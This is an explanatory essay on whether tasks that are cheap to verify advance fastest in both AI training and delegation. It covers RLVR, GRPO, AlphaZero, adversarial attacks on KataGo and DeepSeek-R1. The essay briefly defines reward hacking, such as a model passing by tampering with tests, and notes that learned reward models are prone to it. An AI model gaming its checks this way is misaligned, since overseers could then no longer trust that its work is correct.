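# Whether cheap verification makes a field advance fastest in both AI capability and delegation

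## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

Verification means finding out whether a piece of work is correct or good enough, and the time and effort it takes vary enormously between kinds of work. When a programmer fixes a bug in software that has a good set of tests, a computer can run the tests in seconds and report whether the fix works. No program can score a consultant's memo advising a company to enter the Brazilian market, and the directors will probably disagree about it when it arrives. If they follow the advice, they may wait three years to learn whether it was good, and even then a swing in the exchange rate may have affected the result more than anything in the memo.

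One argument about the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) starts from this difference. It has four premises:

1. AI models improve fastest at tasks that a program can check cheaply, because developers can train the models against the checker.
2. People hand such tasks to AI sooner, because they can tell whether the result is right.
3. Each effect strengthens the other. Better models attract more work, and the work they attract helps developers build better models.
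4. Work that resists cheap checking therefore falls behind, and it stays behind for a long time.

The premises can fail separately. If only the first two are true, software starts ahead of strategy advice in both capability and use, but nothing makes its lead grow. The lead compounds only if the work people delegate improves the next models. The last premise is a forecast, and AI may prove it wrong. Developers can build a learned verifier, a model trained or prompted to score work that no simple program can score, and use its scores in training. A firm can also use an AI reviewer, a model that examines finished work so that its staff check less of it.

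The work that supposedly lags is judgment-heavy work, whose quality is disputed, slow to show or visible only to experts. The forum essay *benchmarking real work* uses the word "fuzzy" for much the same thing: either the goal is unclear, or it is hard to tell whether anyone has reached it. These are different problems, and *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter on that post expects tasks that are merely expensive to check to be automated much sooner than the other hard ones. That seems right, since a client can pay a specialist lawyer to check a contract, but no amount of money can shorten the three years in Brazil.

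### Training against a checker

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and the training procedure makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The first premise relies on a variant called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the rewards come from an automatic checker. This is a program that scores an attempt without a person or a learned model. Examples include answer keys, unit tests (which run parts of a program and compare the output with the expected output) and proof checkers (which confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic).

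*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating such training tasks automatically, describes the loop. The model writes several candidate answers, $a_1, \ldots, a_G$, to a question. The checker $V$ gives each one a reward $r_i = V(a_i)$, which is 1 if it accepts the answer as correct and 0 otherwise. The procedure then updates the model's parameters to make the accepted answers more probable and the rejected ones less so, and moves on to another question.

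Each complete try is called an attempt, or rollout. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at the bug fix and the tests accept three. The update makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those three, and nobody has to read any of the sixteen. This makes the method appealing but also risky, because one of the three may have passed by tampering with the tests. Scoring well on a check without doing what its designers wanted it to measure is called reward hacking.

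### Wei's law and Karpathy's conditions

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gave the first premise its best-known wording. By this "law", the ease with which developers can train AI for a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Nobody has a unit of verifiability, so "proportional" is best read as "more of one goes with more of the other". Wei does break the idea down into five properties:

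1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: the checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

The bug fix with good tests has the first four properties. It may lack the fifth, because a fix either passes or fails. But Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples produces a graded score. The Brazil memo has none of the five. Wei says the properties matter because a neural network learns most when training can take many steps and each step carries a lot of information.

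The fifth property matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. The programmer Alperen Keles gives the example of prime factorization, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number. Checking an answer takes one round of multiplication, but checking a wrong answer doesn't show how wrong it is, so a model has little to learn from when it practises. Keles concludes that a task needs verifiable progress as well as a verifiable result. This objection rules out the claim that AI will solve everything it can check, but not the weaker claim that easy checking speeds up training on tasks where partial success is visible.

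Some of Wei's examples are much faster to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. The second example overstates how easy the checking is, since a layperson can see that the photos load but not whether the site leaks passwords. Other tasks take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers or confirming that someone else's data-processing program is correct. Others take far longer to check. Verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but a trial of its benefits for the general population would take years.

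Where a task falls on this range depends partly on how much work people have put into making it easy to check. A competition problem becomes trivial to check once somebody has written an answer key, and a coding exercise once somebody has written tests that cover it well. The key or tests only have to be written once and can then be used to check any number of attempts. This counts against the fourth premise, that the lag lasts, because a field with no easy check today may get one if enough people want it.

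Wei supports the law with the history of benchmarks, the standard test sets on which researchers compare models. Most benchmarks have been easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them so far. Wei also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks to compare with the easy-to-verify ones, which makes it weaker support for the law than it looks. A fair test needs both kinds of task on a single scale. One candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

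Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar view in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He argues that anyone predicting in the 1980s which jobs computers would take over should have asked which ones a programmer could spell out as explicit rules, such as typing and bookkeeping. For today's AI, the question is whether a system can practise the task. The setting must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the system can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. A replayable environment is a setting that developers can return to the same state and run many times in parallel.

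Wei's list describes the check, but two of Karpathy's three conditions describe the setting of the attempt. This matters for the memo because even a perfect judge of market-entry decisions could not return the company to where it stood before it entered Brazil and let it try again. For tasks that fail the conditions, Karpathy sees only weaker ways to build skill, such as imitating human examples or hoping that skill carries over from elsewhere. He expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that mix real-world knowledge, context and common sense. In a 2026 interview, *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, Karpathy amended the rule to "verifiable" plus "labs care", since laboratories also choose what to train on.

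### Why people hand work over

Both essays are mainly about what models can learn. Karpathy does write that verifiable tasks are more amenable to automation, but to automate a task, a company must also decide to hand the work to a capable model, and a theory of training does not explain that decision.

Delegation means handing a whole task to an AI agent, a model that can act by running commands or editing files, and receiving a finished result. A programmer who assigns a bug to an agent and gets back a finished fix has delegated, while one who accepts suggestions line by line is only getting help. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, adds that delegation also transfers authority and responsibility. It lists eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it, and verifiability is one of them. According to the paper,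 delegation can be "trustless" when verifiability is high, as with mathematical proofs, because the recipient can rely on the check instead of the worker. Tasks that are hard to verify, such as open-ended research, require either a highly trusted worker or expensive supervision. The other characteristics include how much damage a failure would do and whether anyone could undo it, so people may well delegate a harmless task they can't check and keep a dangerous one they can.

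The choice to delegate depends on the checking cost, which is the time or money needed to decide whether to accept one piece of AI work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats a low checking cost and a low cost of doing the task by machine as conditions of safe automation.

Some direct evidence comes from Anthropic (2025), which surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them about their use of its model Claude. The engineers tended to delegate work they could easily verify; one praised Claude for tasks "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They kept strategic thinking to themselves, and design decisions that call for "taste". More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

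The pattern fits the second premise, but the survey cannot isolate the cause. The same engineers also delegated work because it was dull, self-contained or unimportant. They may have kept design work because the models of mid-2025 did it badly, not because it was hard to check. The split between the work they kept and the work they delegated was already changing, as design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of the staff's use of Anthropic's coding agent in six months.

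### Two different checks

Discussions of verifiability often conflate two kinds of check. The training check scores a model's attempts during training. The check at the point of use is whatever check the person or firm receiving the finished work can apply to it.

Solutions to contest mathematics problems can be easy to check during training but hard to check when the model is used. Kim explains in *Rethinking Verifiability* that RLVR on such problems depends on "privileged information", the answer key, which users don't have when they bring the model a new problem. Without the key, Kim argues, checking a solution becomes almost as hard as producing one, because the checker has to work through the derivation.

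Crossing the two checks gives four cases:

| | The recipient can check the result cheaply | The recipient cannot check the result cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| **An automatic checker scores training attempts** | Code with good tests | Contest mathematics |
| **No simple automatic checker exists for training** | Image generation | Strategy advice |

Code belongs in the top left corner only when the tests are good and the recipient has them. A customer who describes an app in two sentences has no test suite. Karpathy describes a homemade app whose users signed in with Google and paid through Stripe. The coding agent matched purchases to accounts by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for the two would have paid and received nothing. A quick test using one address for both would not have revealed the fault.

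In mathematics, if a model delivers a formal proof, the recipient can check it with the same proof checker that the developers used in training. The recipient still has to check by eye whether the formal statement means what they wanted to prove. Keles also warns that a perfect prover does not supply good theorems.

Images, unlike contest mathematics, are easy for the user to check but hard to score automatically. A person who asks for a picture of a red bicycle can tell at a glance whether the result will do. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts images with mathematics and programming, where correct answers can serve as an objective reward; a picture's quality has many dimensions and no answer key. Developers therefore turn to learned verifiers. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026)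 describes one trained on about 5 million pairwise votes, in which people chose between the outputs of more than a hundred image models.

Strategy advice has neither check.

The table also shows where to look for evidence. The claim about training concerns the rows and the claim about delegation concerns the columns. Code has both advantages, so it cannot be used to separate their effects, but contest mathematics and images can, because each has only one. If the training check matters most, models should become strong at contest problems even while users have trouble trusting the answers. If the check at the point of use matters most, people should readily delegate making images even though the training signal for them is poor.

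The third premise, that capability and delegation reinforce each other, is most plausible for code with good tests. A firm accepts a fix because it passes the tests, and developers could use the same test results as a training reward. Users may accept wrong answers to contest mathematics problems, so their acceptance gives developers little information. Their acceptance of images does provide information about taste, but developers must first use it to train a verifier.

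### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of this rests on a general belief that judging work is easier than doing it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that this holds even for creative work, because producing something requires searching a vast space of possibilities and evaluating it does not. Anyone with a checker could in principle produce a solution by proposing candidates until one passes, so the difference between the two tasks is the effort of searching. The P versus NP question in theoretical computer science is whether a clever method can always avoid that search, so that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most experts believe the answer is no.

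That belief concerns only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it doesn't imply that checking is easy in general. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and announce that the product has exactly two prime factors, but confirming this from the product alone is very hard. If the sender includes the two primes, it is easy. The difficulty of checking a result therefore depends on what comes with it, and a recipient can often refuse work that comes without the means to check it.

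Two recent papers argue that checking software has become harder than writing it, a reversal of the usual order. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) contends that reviewing somebody else's 200-line script takes more effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct the author's reasoning, and that the problem grows with the complexity of the task. It argues this from first principles and does not measure how long either task takes. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, a Chinese developer of AI models, argues more broadly that coding agents now produce complex solutions easily, while checking them reliably has become the harder problem. The paper treats every checker as only a stand-in for what the user wanted, which users often cannot state until they see a result that lacks it. Unit tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but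 they cover only a small part of what the user wants. A language model acting as judge covers more, but a stronger model can learn to exploit it. Human experts avoid both faults but are too slow and scarce to score training attempts in bulk.

Even if the Qwen Team is right, the four premises can still hold, because they compare tasks with one another and do not require any particular task to be easier to check than to produce. A bug fix could take ten times as much work to check and still be far easier to check than the memo about Brazil, so the two fields would advance in the same order.

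This reply works better for training than for delegation. Developers can build a test suite once and reuse it for a great many attempts. A person who receives a single script and has to read it can't spread the effort of checking across other scripts. If reading the script takes longer than writing it would have, it makes more sense for them to write it, no matter how much harder the memo would have been to judge.

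## Games and simulators as the earlier case

Developers trained programs against automatic verifiers long before anyone applied RLVR to language models. The rules of a board game determine who has won, so a computer can score any finished game exactly with very little computation. If the first premise is right that easy verification speeds up training, AI should have made rapid progress at games, and it did in backgammon, chess and Go. Harder games, and later attacks on the Go programs, show the limits of relying on an exact score.

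### Self-play in backgammon, Go and chess

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a backgammon program that taught itself by self-play, meaning that it chose the moves for both sides and learned from the results. Its neural network took in a board position and estimated each side's chances of winning. To move, it scored the position after every legal move and picked the best. After each move, the training procedure adjusted the network's weights $w$, the numbers that determine its estimates:

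$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $Y_t$ is the estimate at move $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The sum spreads the correction back over earlier estimates in the same game, and a $\lambda$ below 1 gives older ones less weight. In effect, each estimate shifts towards the one that followed it. After the last move, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$, and this is the only time the network gets outside information about who was winning.

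The weights started out random, and early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the positions of the checkers played about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Later versions also received some hand-designed descriptions of the board. One of them, version 2.1, played 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, and lost by one point overall.

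Go took another two decades. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016, but it had started by learning to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop of four steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. In each position, the network outputs a probability for each move, $p$, and a prediction of the winner, $v$. A search uses both to explore 1,600 simulated lines of play and returns better move probabilities, $\pi$, from which the program picks its move.
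2. The program scores the finished game by the rules. The result $z$ is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. The training procedure updates the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce $l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small.
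4. The updated network plays the next games.

The loop works because the search finds better moves than the network does alone. The network then learns to produce those moves without searching, which gives the next search a better starting point.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days and then beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The same team trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professional moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. This is good evidence for the first premise because it directly compares practice against a checker with imitation of people.

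AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a separate network for each game and then played 100 games against a leading program in each:

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
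|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

### What a perfect simulator supplies

Those training times are short because AlphaZero had a perfect simulator, a program containing the rules of the game. The simulator gives an exact result for every finished game, can easily be reset to any position, and can run in as many copies at once as the hardware allows. DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to generate games, which works out to more than 1,300 chess games a second. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play the 21 million games of Go that AlphaZero played in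 training.

A simulator also helps after training, because the program can use it to look ahead before each move. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Much of its strength therefore depended on trying out moves and undoing them in simulation during a game.

Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength, an advantage that neither Wei's list nor Karpathy's includes. A win or a loss is as crude a signal as whether a proposed prime factorization is correct, and Keles gave factorization as an example of a task with too little visible progress to learn from. But a program playing itself wins about half the time at every level of skill, so it always has both successes and failures to compare. A beginner that played only against a champion would lose every game and learn very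 little from the results.

Tesauro wrote in 1995 that a simulated game can provide almost unlimited experience, whereas a program learning to trade in a financial market might have only a fixed amount of historical data.

### StarCraft and Dota

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build an economy and command hundreds of units in real time. The software reports the winner exactly, as in Go, but plain self-play was not enough. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) gives two reasons. Programs can keep replacing one strategy with another that beats it until the first one works again. They also miss strategies that help only when complete. A player who fights well with ground units does worse at first after switching to aircraft, and random variation will almost never produce the thousands of steps needed to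 build aircraft and use them well.

DeepMind's AlphaStar therefore began by imitating recordings of human games, which alone put it above 84% of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days in a league of current and past agents, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the others. The final version ranked above 99.8% of players. HotHardware's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* reported that the training equaled about 200 years of human play and that 50 to 100 people could still beat the program.

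A smaller experiment by Vinyals and colleagues shows how much the human games mattered. The full method rated 1,540 points on a scale where a player that never acts rates 0. Without data from those games, it rated 149, below the game's "very easy" computer opponent. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, but the game's exact score alone was not enough to get learning started.

OpenAI built a program called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. It learned from self-play rather than human games, but people helped in other ways. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the developers added rewards for things like collecting resources, because a reward for winning alone did not train the program well. They also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as what order to buy items in, and limited the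 game to 17 of its 117 characters. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months, and processed about two million frames of play every two seconds.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although that figure counts as wins 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it.

Both games met all of Karpathy's conditions because developers could reset them, run many attempts and score each one automatically. They were difficult because they were long and open-ended. A game of Dota involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with roughly 150 moves in Go, and the final result says little about which decisions mattered. The first premise still holds, since both programs reached the level of top players, but an easy check of the final result contributes less by itself as tasks get longer.

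### Rehearsal in a learned model

Simulators would matter less if systems could learn from fewer real attempts, but during the 2010s the number of attempts used in training grew. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) gives the equivalent playing time for programs trained to play Atari video games. A standard run of 200 million frames equals 38.5 days of continuous play, and the 100 billion frames behind one leading result equal 52.7 years.

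Ye and colleagues' program, EfficientZero, learned each game from about two hours of play. Across 26 games, it averaged 194% of the human level, with a median of 109%. A few very high scores pull up the average, and the program beat the human score in only 14 games. DQN, an earlier program, had reached similar averages with 500 times as much data.

EfficientZero needed less real play because it learned a model of the game as it played and searched through simulated continuations before each move. Most of the improvement in method was to that model. A game's score gives the model little to learn from, because it is a single number that often doesn't change for long stretches. Ye and colleagues also trained the model to predict the state that followed each action, comparing hundreds of numbers in each prediction with what actually happened.

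Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* suggests that language models might one day practise in a similar way, in simulations they build from a small amount of real experience. Patel calls this speculative because the world is much harder to simulate than a game of Go. EfficientZero also still learned from exact scores in a real game that it could restart. Its success shows that a learned model can replace many real attempts, but not that it can replace checking the result, which takes three years for the company considering Brazil.

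### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

By 2022 the strongest publicly available Go program was KataGo, which trains by self-play much as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. An untrained attacker would have lost every game, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

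The attacker used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before every move. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo does not detect until too late. Human experts have learned to use this method to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

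KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. The original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each:

| Defence | Win rate of a new attacker | Positions KataGo or its replacement examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
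| Extra training positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds, against a different attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences partly worked. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defence won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But every defended program remained vulnerable to some new attack, usually another version of the ring, which human players find easy to avoid.

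When the different network design failed, Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play itself, since a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose. Tesauro had warned of this in 1995. He noted that the dice in backgammon force a program into varied positions, but that in a game without chance it might settle on a "horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results".

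As far as anyone knows, the rules gave the right result for every game in KataGo's training, so this isn't reward hacking. But a checker scores only the attempts a system makes, and KataGo's practice games apparently contained too few of these rings. A program can therefore beat ordinary opponents nearly every time and still fail badly when someone picks the situation. Anyone relying on such a record needs to know whether the cases they care about resemble those in training.

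### Strong play without delegation

AlphaZero's method worked across several games, but the skill it learned in one did not transfer to another. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. A company that wanted to plan its deliveries with the same method would have had to build a delivery simulator and train a new network.

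People didn't hand over much work to these programs either. Backgammon experts came to trust TD-Gammon as an analyst. To compare two moves, they had it play out each resulting position thousands of times with different dice and looked at the average results. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis of this kind, which found that an opening move that had been standard for 30 years was inferior to an alternative. A few top players tried the alternative and won tournaments with it, and the old move virtually disappeared. The players had good ways to check the program's advice and they took it, but they still played their own games.

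Players had no reason to hand their games over to a program, because a person who enters a tournament wants to play. Games therefore show that the first premise can hold without the second, but they are weak evidence on whether the second is true. A spectator can verify who won a game as easily as a training program can, but there was hardly any paid work to delegate. The programs didn't need delegated work to improve, either. AlphaGo Zero produced all of its own training games, so each improvement led to better data for the next.

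## How an automatic checker trains a better model

A Go program that plays against itself always faces an opponent of its own strength. A language model learning to fix bugs has no such opponent, so its developers have to supply tasks of the right difficulty.

### One training step

The usual recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same task, which differ because the model chooses each word partly at random. For a task $q$ with attempts $a_1, \ldots, a_G$ and rewards $r_i$ of 1 or 0, GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the group:

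$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The update then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the bug fix and two pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. The advantage is $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$ for each pass and $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$ for each failure, so each pass counts three times as much as each failure. Every word of a passing attempt gets the same +1.73, including any mistakes that the model later corrected.

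The update changes the parameters $\theta$ to increase this objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

Here $\rho_i = \pi_\theta(a_i \mid q)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid q)$ is the probability of attempt $a_i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. A value of 1.1 means the attempt has become 10% more likely. The clip removes any further benefit once the ratio has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ in the intended direction, so a few lucky attempts can't change the model too much at once. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

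An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this saves the memory the second network would need, but developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per task.

### Why tasks must be of middling difficulty

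If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards do not change the model. In practice, programmers add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Sum of all eight, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
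| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A group of attempts at a problem contributes most to training when half of them pass. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problems a model most needs to learn from, those just beyond its reach, are the most likely to produce no training signal. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 will contain no success 85% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from those groups, however cheap the checker is to run.

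The right difficulty also changes as the model improves. A bug that the model fixed in only some of its attempts in the first week may be one it fixes every time in the second. Cai and colleagues therefore retest the model between rounds of training and sort the problems by how many attempts it needs to reach a first success. A problem is easy if the first attempt works, and "beyond" the model if 256 attempts all fail. Developers therefore still have to find suitable tasks, even though the checker grades the attempts.

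### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named RLVR in *Tülu 3*. At the time, developers commonly scored attempts with a reward model, a learned verifier trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model with a function that awarded 10 points for a correct answer and none otherwise, and kept the rest of the set-up. They trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts covering school arithmetic, competition mathematics and instructions with constraints that a program could check.

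The first results were modest. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set. A 70-billion-parameter model didn't improve on GSM8K. It already scored 93.5%, so most of its groups on those problems would have contained only passes. When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the checker's verdicts, the results became noisier.

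The gains became much larger in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero using only GRPO and automatic checkers. The company started from a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. The checkers compared mathematical answers with an answer key and ran code against test cases. The model earned a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had found such models prone to reward hacking in long training runs.

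On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. On problems in the hardest fifth of MATH's difficulty scale, it rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's answers grew longer, and it went back over its own steps more often, using words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as frequently. Nobody had given it examples of this. The answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, and the accuracy check penalized neither problem.

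DeepSeek then built a more usable model, R1, in several stages, one of which shows how narrow a checker's effect can be. During the first round of reinforcement learning, accuracy on AIME rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two other benchmarks, where a language model judges the answers, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. This fits the first premise, that AI improves fastest where a program can check the work.

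The final stage added reward models for general requests, and the same two scores rose to 87.6 and 92.3. These gains are evidence against a lasting lag, but weaker than they appear, because DeepSeek had created the reward model's training data using the judging prompt from one of the two benchmarks, so the training partly prepared the model for that test. DeepSeek also used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them risked reward hacking.

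Developers have since extended the method from answers to actions. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) trained an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. When the agent finishes, a program inspects the files and applications on the machine to check whether the task succeeded. On the team's own set of 100 long office tasks, the agent completed 41.0%, compared with 23.3% for the model it started from. The team had also trained the agent on recorded examples, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the difference.

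### What a million checks would cost

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Guo and colleagues put the cost at $202,000, assuming that each graphics processor rents for $2 an hour. That is just under four cents per attempt. If checking each attempt had cost a dollar, the checks would have cost about 26 times as much as the rest of the training.

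The next table compares three kinds of check. The times and prices are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, with a processor core at 5 cents an hour and a specialist at $100 an hour.

| Check | Assumed time per attempt | Time for a million attempts | Cost of a million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 10 seconds | 2,800 core-hours | $140 |
| Proof check | 1 minute | 16,700 core-hours | $830 |
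| Expert grade | 30 minutes | 500,000 working hours | $50 million |

Real checks vary widely, but even if the machine checks took ten times as long, a million of either kind would cost less than $10,000. A thousand cores could run the unit tests in under three hours. The expert grades would take 250 specialists a year.

Expert grading would also slow training down, because a standard training loop can't take its next step until the grades for the last one arrive. If DeepSeek had hired 512 experts to grade each step's 512 attempts at the same time, working day and night and spending half an hour on each attempt, grading all 10,400 steps would have taken 217 days, while R1-Zero's whole training took about eight.

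Slow tests can limit automatic checking too. Guo and colleagues wrote that they had not used reinforcement learning extensively on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. R1 scored 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, up from 36.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier general model. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixes to real software, where the score rose from 42.0% to 49.2%. Tests score both kinds of work, so the comparison supports Wei's view that a check's speed matters as well as its existence. The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in how much training data DeepSeek had, so speed may not explain the whole gap.

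Guo and colleagues left proofs out of R1's mathematics training because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. That is true of proofs in ordinary prose, which someone has to read, but not of proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that includes a proof checker.

A proof checker has an advantage over an answer key as a training reward because it gives no reward to a proof with a gap in it. An answer key rewards a model that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning, or that guesses correctly, which happens a quarter of the time on multiple-choice questions with four options. But somebody has to translate the problems into Lean, and if a translation contains a mistake, the checker will reward correct proofs of the wrong statement. The checker also doesn't help with theorems so hard that every attempt fails, because the model learns from differences in reward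 between attempts at the same theorem.

### Searching against a checker without retraining

A checker can produce better results even if the model never changes. The user has the model make many attempts at one problem, runs the checker on each and keeps the one that passes or scores highest. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

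$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a valid Lean proof on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of finding one in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. Lean checks each attempt automatically, so nobody needs to read the failures. It also reports where a proof fails and what remains to be proved, so the model can repair a failed attempt instead of starting again.

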